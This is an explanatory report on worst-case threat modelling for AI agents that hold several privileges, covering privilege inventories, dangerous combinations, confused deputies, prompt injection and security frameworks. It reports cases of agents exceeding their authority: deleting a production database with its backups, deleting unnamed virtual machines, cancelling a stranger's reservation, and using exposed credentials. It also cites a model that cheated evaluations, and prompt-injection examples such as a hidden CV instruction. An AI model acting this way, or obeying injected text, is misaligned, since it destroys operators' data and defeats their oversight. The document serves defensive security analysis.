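# Worst-case threat modelling for AI agents that hold several privileges at once

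## Agents, privileges and worst-case analysis

In worst-case threat modelling, a method from computer security, an analyst lists what a program can reach and change, assumes it will use that access as harmfully as its abilities allow, and works out what harm could result. The method is relevant to AI agents because operators now let them work unattended on real systems, often with administrator rights and working credentials, and no theory yet guarantees how they will behave.

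### How an agent turns text into actions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output leads to actions on real systems. The model itself only produces text. A developer wraps it in a program that has tools for reading files, running commands or sending network requests. The program gives the model a task and a description of the tools. The model replies in an agreed format with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the command that runs a project's tests. The program runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and asks for the next step, until the model's output marks the task as finished. The program carries out every action, using whatever access it has.

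*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, and attributes the difference in risk between chatbots and agents to the action part. A mistake that would misinform a chatbot's reader can, in an agent, alter a file system or send money to the wrong account. The survey adds that actions that look harmless individually can do serious damage in sequence.

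In an invented example, a maintenance agent fixes bugs overnight while nobody watches. It holds six privileges at once: root access (administrator control of its machine), write tokens (credentials for changing code), open egress (unrestricted outbound connections), live keys (working credentials for production services), a privileged container (one with little separation from its host machine) and a full toolchain (compilers and other tools for building software). If the model mistakenly outputs a command to delete a database, the company might lose only a few minutes if the command runs on a disposable copy, but it would lose its customer records if the same command ran on the production server.

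Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, writes an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the tools, E the environment in which they run and P the authority available to the agent. Safety training works on M alone. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, measured how much the other components matter. They ran 406 adversarial tasks against five models on OpenClaw, a widely used always-on agent platform, and two related platforms, and checked whether planted credentials turned up where they should not. SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences, cut the attackers' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was near 22% on every platform, so the choice of model clearly matters too. But malicious plugins, which load straight into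 the agent's process, succeeded every time on every unhardened configuration, whichever model was in use. Part of SeClaw's advantage came from removing features, including the loader for some of those plugins, which also changed what the environment allows.

### The vocabulary of access

A *threat model* states what an analyst wants to protect, against what, and under which assumptions. For the maintenance agent, it might assume that the agent may misuse anything it holds, and require that the agent still be unable to destroy production data. The production data is an *asset*, something worth protecting. A *trust boundary* separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, and data crosses one whenever the agent reads a bug report that a stranger wrote. A designer of conventional software can draw these boundaries in advance because the program fetches its data from a fixed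 set of places, but an agent picks its sources as it runs, which blurs the line between trusted and untrusted input. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this blurring among the main obstacles to securing agents.

A *privilege* is anything that lets the agent read, change, run or reach something. It may be a permission, a credential such as the password to a test database, a network route or a program. The agent's *effective privileges* are what it can do in its environment, as opposed to what its operators meant to grant. For example, Goel points out that build pipelines, the automated systems that test and release software, often run with production credentials and permission to deploy. An agent that can write scripts and start such a pipeline can therefore in effect deploy software, even if its operators meant only to let it start the pipeline and its own container has no permission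 to deploy.

The gap between granted and effective privileges is an old problem. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to find out whether a user named O'Hara could access file X. Reading a permission list line by line shows only whether O'Hara has permission now. One must also check whether O'Hara can change that permission, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on.

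### Least privilege

The same paper contains the classic statement of *least privilege*, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses less likely and leaves an investigator fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong.

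The principle is hard to apply to agents. An operator who asks for "whatever bugs came in today" cannot say beforehand which files, services and programs the work will need, and Lu and colleagues note that tight limits make an agent less useful while loose ones expose the system. Ordinary operating systems also divide authority coarsely. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), observed that systems based on access control lists (lists of who may use each resource) normally attach permissions to user accounts, without distinguishing between the programs running under them. An agent that an engineer starts under her own account therefore gets her authority. Niu and colleagues found that the add-ons users install also inherit the agent's full privilege when they load.

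Least privilege has a limit that better engineering would not remove. It restricts an agent to the privileges its job needs, but some jobs need a dangerous combination. If the maintenance agent must read credentials, change code and reach outside services to fix bugs, it can fully comply with least privilege and still be able to do great harm.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

Harm can occur without anyone breaking a rule. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The engineers also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file in that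 directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy argued that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when the engineers added the licence. The obvious patches were inadequate because a rule against writing to SYSX would have blocked legitimate requests, and a rule protecting the billing file by name would have missed the other sensitive files beside it. He located the fault in the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence that Tymshare gave it. There was no way to specify in the compiler which authority to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and carries the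 right to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user with no right to the billing records could not supply one for them.

Miller and colleagues named the underlying condition *ambient authority*, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a Unix program presents no credential when it asks to open a file. Whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. For an agent, the standard case is an access key stored in an environment variable, a setting that every command the agent runs can read. The key works whether the operator wanted the command or it came from a stranger's text.

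### Prompt injection

When that stranger's text makes the agent follow the stranger's instructions, the attack is called *prompt injection*. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. Databases once suffered from a similar confusion between data and commands, and developers fixed it by sending the two separately, so that the database engine never treats data as a command. David C doubts that language models can be fixed in this way, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in division between instructions and data. Training and filters make a successful attack less likely, but still possible. He therefore describes the model as an "inherently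 confusable deputy" and concludes that designers should take the impact of prompt injection to be the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

An agent can cause harm without an outside attacker. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes a consumer agent that set out to book a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked to. The booking service let callers cancel reservations without checking whose they were, so the agent used only access that it legitimately had. CoSAI recommends treating an agent as an insider, and stresses that the word refers to capability and access, not intent. An analyst who follows that advice can work out what a set of privileges permits before deciding whether error, hijacking or the agent's own initiative is the most likely cause of harm.

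### Typical, expected and worst-case behaviour

"Is this agent safe?" can stand for three questions, and they have different answers.

An agent's usual behaviour can be observed by running it. Goel gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of four risky scenarios, with no special defences. The agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs in the mildest scenario, where it used a command shell although plain file tools would have been enough, and in every run of the two scenarios that exposed secrets. Ten runs are enough to show that a behaviour is common, but they can easily miss a rare one. A fault that occurs once in twenty runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a set of ten. Figures like these help an operator choose between models and decide how much of the agent's work a person should check.

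What the agent is expected to cost is an average over good and bad nights. *Expected loss* multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the products:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance agent breaks the build on one night in twenty at a cost of $2,000, and destroys production data on one night in ten thousand at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $100 plus $500, or $600 a night. That figure is useful for budgeting, insurance and deciding whether a control is worth its price. The small probability is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has watched the agent for ten thousand nights, and if an attacker chooses what the agent reads, its record on quiet nights is little guide to what it will do during an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder met the same difficulty when they considered rating a protection mechanism by the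 effort needed to defeat it. Attackers often succeed indirectly, for example by finding an error in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long such a search will take.

The worst the agent could do with what it holds is the largest loss that its effective privileges and abilities allow. In the example it is $5 million, whether the chance of that loss is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Removing a privilege can lower this figure, as can a control that holds regardless of what the model outputs. Better model behaviour does not lower it, and greater capability can raise it. This is the figure to consult when deciding which privileges one agent may hold together, where to put isolation, and whether the agent may run unattended. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, it may be a poor use for a language model.

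Worst-case analysis used alone would rule out almost every useful agent, since any agent that can change a file can also damage it. When money and time are short, teams also need to consider how likely each harm is. Teams more often make the opposite mistake, citing months of good behaviour as grounds for giving an agent another privilege. That record is evidence about the agent's habits and doesn't account for the new actions the privilege would make possible.

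### Two harmless privileges and a leak

Two privileges are enough to show why separate reviews fail. Suppose one team lets the maintenance agent read a file that contains a secret, because the agent has no way to send anything out. Another team lets it open outbound connections, because it has no secret to send. Each decision would be correct if the agent held only that privilege, but with both it can leak the secret.

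Lu and colleagues state the pair formally. Let f be the sensitive file, s an outbound connection, P(x, Agent) the set of permissions the agent has on x, and C everything whose content is available to the agent:

Read ∈ P(f, Agent) ⇒ f ∈ C

Write ∈ P(s, Agent) and f ∈ C ⇒ Leaked(f)

Under the first line, an agent with permission to read the file can obtain its content. Under the second, having that content and permission to send counts as a leak. This is a worst-case rule and would be too strong as a forecast, since most agents that could leak a file will not. Lu and colleagues adopt it because information follows no fixed path through an agent, so an analyst has no grounds for ruling out the leak. The rule does not require banning either privilege. Their system, for instance, withdraws outbound connections only after the agent has read something sensitive.

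An agent that holds two privileges can cause a leak that neither privilege allows alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general result that two sets of capabilities can each be unable to reach a forbidden result while their union can reach it. A diagram in which each arrow runs from one capability to another cannot show this, because no arrow leads to the leak from either privilege alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and claims novelty for the formal treatment of AI systems. Agents can easily end up with such combinations because, as *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) notes, an agent that installs several add-ons in effect acquires all their capabilities together.

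In this example, "harmless" means only that there is no risk of a leak. If the secret is a database password, the agent may be able to delete records without any outside connection, and an outbound connection can bring hostile text in as well as carry secrets out. An analyst therefore has to repeat the exercise for each harm on the list. The connection can also be indirect, since an agent that can write to a public code repository can send secrets out that way even when every direct route to the internet is closed.

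## The parts of the threat model and how they are written down

An analyst can keep two privileges and one possible leak in mind, but an analysis of six privileges and several possible harms needs a document that other people can check. The analyst writes its eight parts in order because each draws on the ones before it: the inventory of effective privileges, the assets and outcomes, the assumptions about the agent, the trusted components, the combinations that reach each outcome, the existing barriers, the ranked mitigations, and the events that force a revision.

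### Inventory of effective privileges

The maintenance agent runs as root in a privileged container on a build server, which compiles the company's software and prepares it for release. It holds a token that lets it write to all the company's repositories (stores of source code and its history), one of which is public. It can contact any address on the internet. Its environment contains a live cloud key, and it has compilers, a shell for running commands, and package managers for installing other people's software. The company granted each privilege for an ordinary reason. For example, the agent can write to every repository because bugs turn up in any of them, and it can contact any address because builds fetch components from so many sites that nobody wanted to maintain a list of permitted ones.

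The inventory splits this description into lines that someone can verify. Each line names a resource, what the agent can do with it, where the access comes from, when it expires, who is responsible for it and how the analyst checked. The four components in Goel's tuple (model, tools, environment and authority) make a good checklist. An analyst who read only the tool list would find a shell but miss the cloud key, which is in the environment. Logs need a line too because, as Goel points out, a build pipeline's logs may contain tokens the agent can read.

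*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 works on how agents get permission to act. It adds fields that an inventory of ordinary software would lack, including the agent's memory stores, the sources it retrieves text from, its right to create sub-agents (further agents that do part of a task) and the thresholds above which a person must approve an action. It recommends recording the result as a *capability graph*, which shows the tools an agent can call, the data that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the person accountable for it. For the maintenance agent, the graph would show that bug reports from strangers feed the same process that holds the cloud key.

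A common mistake is to copy a grant's purpose from the request form instead of recording the permissions it gives. The entry "cloud key for running tests" gives the reason for the key but omits what anyone holding it can do. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at PocketOS, a software company serving car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May 2026 and deleted a production database with all its backups. The chief executive claimed that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. If he is right, an accurate inventory would have shown a reviewer that permission beforehand.

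### Assets and outcomes

An outcome is a harm done to an asset or through it. The company wants to prevent four outcomes: disclosure of customer data, destruction of production data, tampered software shipped to customers, and copies of the agent running where the operator cannot stop them.

Each outcome should be worded precisely enough that two people can agree on whether it has happened. Most people would not call a database destroyed if the company can restore it from backup within an hour, so an entry for data destruction has to cover the backups as well. A "copy of the agent" means the program that runs the loop together with access to some model.

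American agencies already advise developers to plan for something close to the fourth outcome, though it may look far-fetched for a program that fixes bugs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It recommends that they map and restrict the ways an agent could persist, especially channels for copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or for running a model unmonitored. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI by that name, as Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains.

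Analysts go wrong here when they list causes as outcomes. Prompt injection, for example, is a cause that can lead to any of the four outcomes or to none. A list organised by cause tends to describe the same database leak once for each way it could start, and it can omit a database that an agent deletes by mistake.

### Assumptions about the agent

The analyst next records how capable and how hostile the agent may be, because the same inventory gives different results under different assumptions. Goel treats agents as benign but fallible and assumes that the underlying machines and services work correctly. An analyst who adopts this threat model has no reason to ask whether the agent could break out of its container. That question becomes central under the threat model of Lu and colleagues, who assume that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that outside input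 will eventually turn them malicious. Surapani and colleagues take a position between these, treating the model as unreliable and recommending that its output be only one input to a decision about permission.

This part also lists the threat sources that the analysis covers: error, hijacking by an outsider, and the agent's own unauthorised initiative. Borrowing a definition can easily leave one of them out. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed, which excludes harm from prompt injection. That definition suits a guide to agents that act on their own initiative, but a company that used it for its whole threat model would miss hijacking.

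### Trusted components

This part of a threat model lists what the analysis assumes. Lu and colleagues sort a system's components into four groups. They trust the software and hardware that enforce their rules and assume these have no vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such products exist. They class the host machine's operating system as protected, which means they assume it will not act maliciously but could be compromised. The agent and everything else in its container are untrusted. Code that the agent downloads or generates is external and gets a further layer of isolation.

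A component cannot be trusted if any line of the inventory lets the agent change it, and checking for this catches most errors in this list. Logs on the build server fail because an administrator can edit them. The host machine fails because the agent's container is privileged. The cloud provider's permission checks pass because they run on machines the agent doesn't control. Backups pass only if the live key cannot delete them.

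The analyst should also state what the analysis leaves out, so that nobody later assumes an omitted threat was examined and ruled out. Lu and colleagues exclude attacks that only make a system unavailable, flaws in the software the agent uses, and certain attacks on processors. Surapani and colleagues exclude tampering with model weights, manipulation during training, and compromised hardware, except where these directly affect permissions at run time. These limits are reasonable for research papers, but a hospital could hardly ignore attacks that take its systems offline.

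### Combinations that reach each outcome

For each outcome, the analyst lists every minimal dangerous combination, which is a set of privileges that allows the outcome but no longer allows it if any one of them is removed. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example of the leak through a readable file and an outbound connection. In it, a personal assistant agent reads local files and sends email so that it can attach documents to meeting reminders.

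For the maintenance agent, live keys and open egress together allow disclosure of customer records if the cloud key can read them. Live keys and write tokens allow the same outcome through the public repository, as long as the agent can still reach the cloud service and the code host. An analyst who stopped after finding the first pair would wrongly conclude that network limits prevent disclosure. Listing all six privileges against every outcome would be accurate but would not show which privilege to remove.

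Some outcomes require few privileges. If the cloud key can delete both a database and its backups, an agent that holds the key and can reach the cloud service can destroy production data without any other privilege. This outcome belongs in the list even though it doesn't look like the result of combining privileges.

### Existing barriers

A barrier is a control that must fail before an outcome can happen. Beside each combination, the analyst lists its barriers, what each one depends on and when someone last tested it.

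Many useful controls do not count in a worst-case analysis. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task. An instruction to leave production systems alone may well prevent mistakes, but it works only if the model follows it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises firms not to rely on the safety features built into a model. A log that an engineer reads the next morning doesn't count either, because it helps to investigate a leak but doesn't stop it.

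Other controls were once barriers but have lapsed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes systems that check permissions once at start-up and then reuse the result, so an attacker who arrives later can use an approval that no longer fits the situation. Analysts also overcount controls. Two controls on the build server count as one if an agent with root access can switch off both.

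### Ranked mitigations and events that force a revision

Each mitigation has an entry naming the change, the combinations it breaks, who will make it, how much usefulness the agent loses and how someone will test it. The ranking then weighs those combinations by likelihood and harm. "Replace the cloud key with one that cannot read customer records" is specific enough to include as written. "Improve key management" is too vague because nobody can tell which combination it breaks or when it is finished.

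The last part lists the events that invalidate the document. An agent's reach can grow without anyone changing its code. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. They recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool, a tool's definition changes or the agent delegates work to a sub-agent. ASD's ACSC describes a scenario in which an organisation grants a purchasing agent broad access and checks its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow, inherits the agent's authority and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments.

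For the maintenance agent, the list would include a new tool, a new key, a private repository made public and another program moved onto the build server. It should also include a stronger model, which leaves the inventory unchanged but alters the assumptions about what the agent can do. A barrier that stopped the previous model may not stop the new one. *Key Practices* also calls for a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

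Teams often replace these triggers with an annual review, which can leave a new key unexamined for months. Building the trigger into the process that makes the change is safer. For example, the system that issues keys can block each new key until someone updates the inventory.

### A sample row

The table fills in one row for the maintenance agent, with the fields set out vertically. All the details are invented.

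| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Disclosure of customer data |
| Combination | Live keys and open egress |
| Verified privileges | The cloud key can read the customer database. The container can contact any address. |
| Assumptions | The agent may misuse anything it holds, through error, hijacking or its own initiative. It can send network requests even without the toolchain. |
| Trusted components | The cloud provider's permission checks |
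| Existing barriers | None. The instruction to avoid production systems depends on the model, and engineers read the network log only in the morning. |
| Proposed mitigation | Replace the key with one that cannot read customer records |
| Other combinations it breaks | Live keys and write tokens, through the public repository |
| Open question | Does any other program on the build server hold a key to the customer database? |
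| Owner and test | The cloud team tries to read a dummy customer record with the new key and confirms that the provider refuses |
| Revise when | The key's permissions change, another program moves onto the server, or the operator changes the model |

The open question is whether root access in a privileged container gives the agent more than its own credentials. If it does, the new key alone would not prevent disclosure, and the analyst would have to add a combination that includes the privileged container.

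### What established frameworks contribute

Several established frameworks can help an analyst fill in these fields, but they differ in whether they would lead the analyst to record the live key and the open connection together or in separate entries.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst usually draws a diagram of the system and goes through the list for each element. This is a thorough way to find assets and trust boundaries. On the build server, the method would probably produce one disclosure entry for the key and another for the network connection, but nothing in the list prompts the analyst to combine them.

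The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software, is also a list of single threats, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, poisoned memory and rogue agents. Its launch post (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of the entries to real incidents. The list is most useful for writing the assumptions, because it covers many ways harm can begin. A leak through the maintenance agent could fall under goal hijacking, tool misuse or rogue agents, depending on its cause, although the same two privileges would be responsible each time. The entry for cascading failures does concern interactions, but of a different kind, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines.

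MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, kept by an American research organisation. It groups attackers' techniques by goal, from reconnaissance to damage. Its case studies show how one technique led to the next in past attacks, but not which privileges would be enough to attack a new system. ASD's ACSC recommends ATLAS for threat modelling, but warns that it concentrates on weaknesses of language models and may miss some attacks specific to agents.

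MAESTRO, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, comes closer. It divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, the data, the agent's software framework and the infrastructure. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for those that cross layers. The cross-layer step can reveal combinations that a list would miss, such as hostile text in the data layer reaching a tool in the framework layer. But the cloud key and the open connection both belong to the infrastructure layer, so an analyst could complete the cross-layer step without pairing them.

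Attack trees deal with combinations directly. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, described them in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top and the ways to reach it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that must all succeed. In Schneier's example of opening a safe, a thief can learn the combination by eavesdropping only if the thief listens to a conversation and also gets the owner to say the combination aloud. For disclosure by the maintenance agent, the tree would have two necessary steps, getting the data and sending it out:

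live keys AND (open egress OR write tokens)

Multiplying this out gives both pairs found earlier. The method's weakness is that a tree contains only the branches its author thought of. An analyst who forgot that one repository is public would draw a tree that looks complete but lacks a branch, so the inventory still has to come first.

Two of the papers on agents also make combination a category. Goel's list of risks includes "composition and chaining", where no single tool call is unsafe but the sequence is. Surapani and colleagues name six threats: calls to a tool without sufficient authority, escalation of privilege, confused deputies, prompt injection that bypasses authorisation, data exfiltration, and audit failure, where nobody can trace an action back to the person and policy behind it. They define exfiltration as permitted read access combined with a tool that transmits, which is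 the pair in the sample row. The other five threats do not require a combination, so someone using the list would find the leak more reliably than a route to tampered software. Surapani and colleagues also name limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in current systems for authorising agents.

### Government guidance

Current official guidance covers controls better than combinations of privileges. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege, strict lists of permitted network addresses and infrastructure that operators use once and discard. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. That advice applies to the list of trusted components as much as to the barriers, since a component with a known misconfiguration should not be on the list. The British guidance also urges isolation, oversight and tight access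 controls, as Mascellino (2026) reported for the security press in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Heaton reports that the guidance starts with the choice of whether the agent only suggests actions, acts with a person approving each step or acts alone. The inventory should record this level of autonomy, because a required approval can be a barrier that an unattended agent lacks.

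In October 2026 NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Biometric Update reports that stopping a confused deputy takes several of them together, including least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules. A company may therefore have adopted one of these controls and still have no working barrier to record in the barriers field.

ASD's ACSC comes closest to requiring an analysis of combinations. It divides agent risks into five classes (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability) and says that analysing each component separately is not enough, because risks often arise from interactions. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method in which the analyst starts from unacceptable losses and looks for control actions that could lead to them. This fits a document organised by outcome, but ACSC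 does not explain how to derive combinations from a list of privileges. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access to critical systems. The maintenance agent already goes against that advice because it holds a production key and a token for every repository.

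## What to assume about the agent

The harm the maintenance agent could do with its production key and repository token depends partly on what the analyst assumes about the agent. Published threat models differ in these assumptions, and the choice affects which barriers count.

### Three threat sources

Suppose the agent's cloud key can delete the customer database and its backups. The agent might delete them in *error*, because it mistakes the production database for a test copy. It might delete them through *hijacking*, by following instructions in a stranger's bug report. Or it might act on its *own unauthorised initiative*, which doesn't require ill will. For example, if a build fails for lack of storage, the agent might delete the database to make room, although nobody told it to free any space.

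The cloud provider receives the same request in all three cases, and the company loses the same records. A key that cannot delete anything would prevent all three deletions, while controls aimed at one cause don't address the others. Clearer database names make the mistake less likely but don't help against a hostile bug report, and a filter for hostile text won't stop an agent that is trying to finish its build.

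Real cases can be hard to assign to a single source. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped their processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. An investigator could call this a mistake about which machines the user meant, or an unauthorised decision to substitute others. Either way, the model could do this only because its permissions covered machines the user had not named.

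Hijacking can be easier to recognise. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report that a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories.

The threat sources differ in likelihood and skill. A hijacker can choose the moment, try repeatedly and supply knowledge the agent lacks. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hostile prompt containing details of an unpublished software flaw. By contrast, an agent that deletes the wrong database by accident has no reason to alter the logs afterwards. These differences affect which scenarios to fix first, but hardly change what the agent can do with its privileges.

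### Four published assumptions

Goel's "benign but fallible" agent follows its training and instructions, but may misread what the user wants, make errors or follow hostile input. Attackers can influence it only through material it reads, since they cannot change its code or the machines it runs on. These assumptions cover error and hijacking, but mostly leave out harm the agent causes on its own initiative. Their mildness makes Goel's conclusions harder to dismiss. If an agent with no bad intent, on machines with no flaws, can still leak secrets because its tools carry too much authority, a sceptic cannot object that the analysis depends on a far-fetched threat.

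Lu and colleagues make the much harsher assumptions that agents can attack any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious". They argue that companies have deployed agents faster than anyone has understood them, and that agents constantly read unchecked material from the internet. These points justify planning for a malicious agent, but they don't show that every agent will become one, and Lu and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. The word "lured" describes hijacking, but a system that can confine a hijacked agent should also confine one acting on its own initiative.

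Parkinson and colleagues take a more cautious position in their proposal for *elastic least privilege*, in which an agent starts with little authority and borrows more for a limited time. They treat the model, everything in its context, its sub-agents and the servers that provide its tools as potentially adversarial. They trust the service that issues credentials, the permission checks at each resource, the stored limits and an append-only log. They assume that owners may make mistakes but mean no harm. The design is meant to limit the extra authority an agent holds over any period, however the agent behaves. They leave open how well it would work in practice.

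CoSAI's comparison of an agent to an insider covers both a well-meaning agent that works around a control to finish its task and one that an attacker has turned against its operator. Employers already take this approach with staff, for example by requiring two signatures on a large payment even when they don't suspect their accountant of theft. The comparison also draws attention to misuse of properly granted access, such as the booking agent's cancellation of a stranger's gym class, which no container could have prevented. The comparison has one weakness. Employees usually fear being caught, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent has no fear of an audit, so its limits need enforcement.

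"Potentially adversarial" is the most useful description of the maintenance agent. With it, an analyst can ask what would happen if the agent acted against its operator, without having to predict that it will.

### The argument for assuming the worst

The case for worst-case assumptions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Testing cannot set an upper limit on how harmfully an agent will behave.
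2. An analyst can set an upper limit on what a group of privileges permits.
3. A limit on harm should therefore rest on the privileges.

Testing can show that a behaviour is rare under conditions like those of the test. If n independent runs produce no harm, the highest rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

Three hundred clean nights are therefore compatible with a rate of one harmful night in a hundred. Supporting a claim of one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 clean nights, or 82 years with one agent. The formula also assumes that future nights will resemble past ones, but an attacker who writes the bug reports can make them different.

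In OpenAI's tests of known prompt injection attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. It scored 0.910 against attacks through search and function calls, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1. If 0.910 means that 91 in 100 attacks fail, an attacker with twenty independent attempts would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. New kinds of attack might succeed more often.

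Evaluators sometimes cannot measure a model's capabilities reliably. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. The first premise therefore holds for how severe the worst case could be, but not for how often harm occurs in ordinary use, which tests can show.

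The claim that privileges can be bounded looks safer, because platforms write permissions down. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose user signs in to GitHub, a code-hosting service, with a broad access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools, so the assistant has far more authority than this task needs, but someone can still list that authority. The other excess privileges they report can also be listed, including those in a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged.

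Undeclared privileges are a more serious problem. Parkinson and colleagues exclude credentials and channels missing from the declared deployment. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI found that its agents had used credentials that other people had left exposed on the public internet. A list of the privileges OpenAI had granted would not have included them. Open egress potentially gives the maintenance agent every working credential it can find online, so that part of its inventory is open-ended.

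An agent's privileges limit what it can do only if they are all inventoried and properly enforced. They are still a better foundation for a threat model than the agent's observed behaviour, because an engineer can test a permission directly. If the cloud provider refuses to let a key delete a dummy database, it will refuse again tomorrow, whatever the agent has read since, unless someone changes the permission or finds a flaw in the check.

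The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the operator needs a limit at all. An operator whose agent only corrects spelling in draft documents may care more about the average result.

### Objections to worst-case thinking

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier (2010) criticised the habit of imagining the worst outcome and then treating it as certain. He argued that this covers only half of a cost-benefit decision, because it considers what might go wrong and ignores the benefits of the activity. An operator who refused an agent every privilege with a bad worst case would deserve this criticism. Narrowing an agent's access and asking a person to approve each extension may also cause many interruptions for little protection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

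Schneier also objected that worst-case thinking requires anyone who supports an action to prove that disaster is impossible. No operator could meet that standard for an agent that can change files. But he accepted that whoever proposes a change should justify it against the status quo. Giving an agent another privilege is such a change, so it is reasonable to ask whoever requests the privilege why the work needs it.

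He also complains that worst-case reasoning can support opposite decisions. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a society might run short of power and collapse. The maintenance agent might destroy the database, but without the agent a security bug might stay open overnight and let an intruder destroy the database. Comparing worst cases will not settle whether to use the agent, but it works better for choosing between two versions of the same agent. If both can fix the bug and only one can delete the backups, the one that can't is the better choice, however likely either disaster is.

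Schneier argued that worst-case thinking replaces what people know with what they can imagine. This criticism largely doesn't apply to an inventory of tested permissions, but it applies more to assumptions about an agent's abilities. Probabilities are not always a safe alternative. A commenter on Schneier's essay replied that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance.

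A related criticism is that worst-case planning makes every scenario critical. Securosis' *Possibility is not Probability* accepts that planners may sometimes assume that anything that can happen will happen, but argues that a security design cannot treat all threats as equal. Another of Schneier's readers wrote that their employer made staff fix theoretical flaws while ignoring weak passwords that an intruder might actually use.

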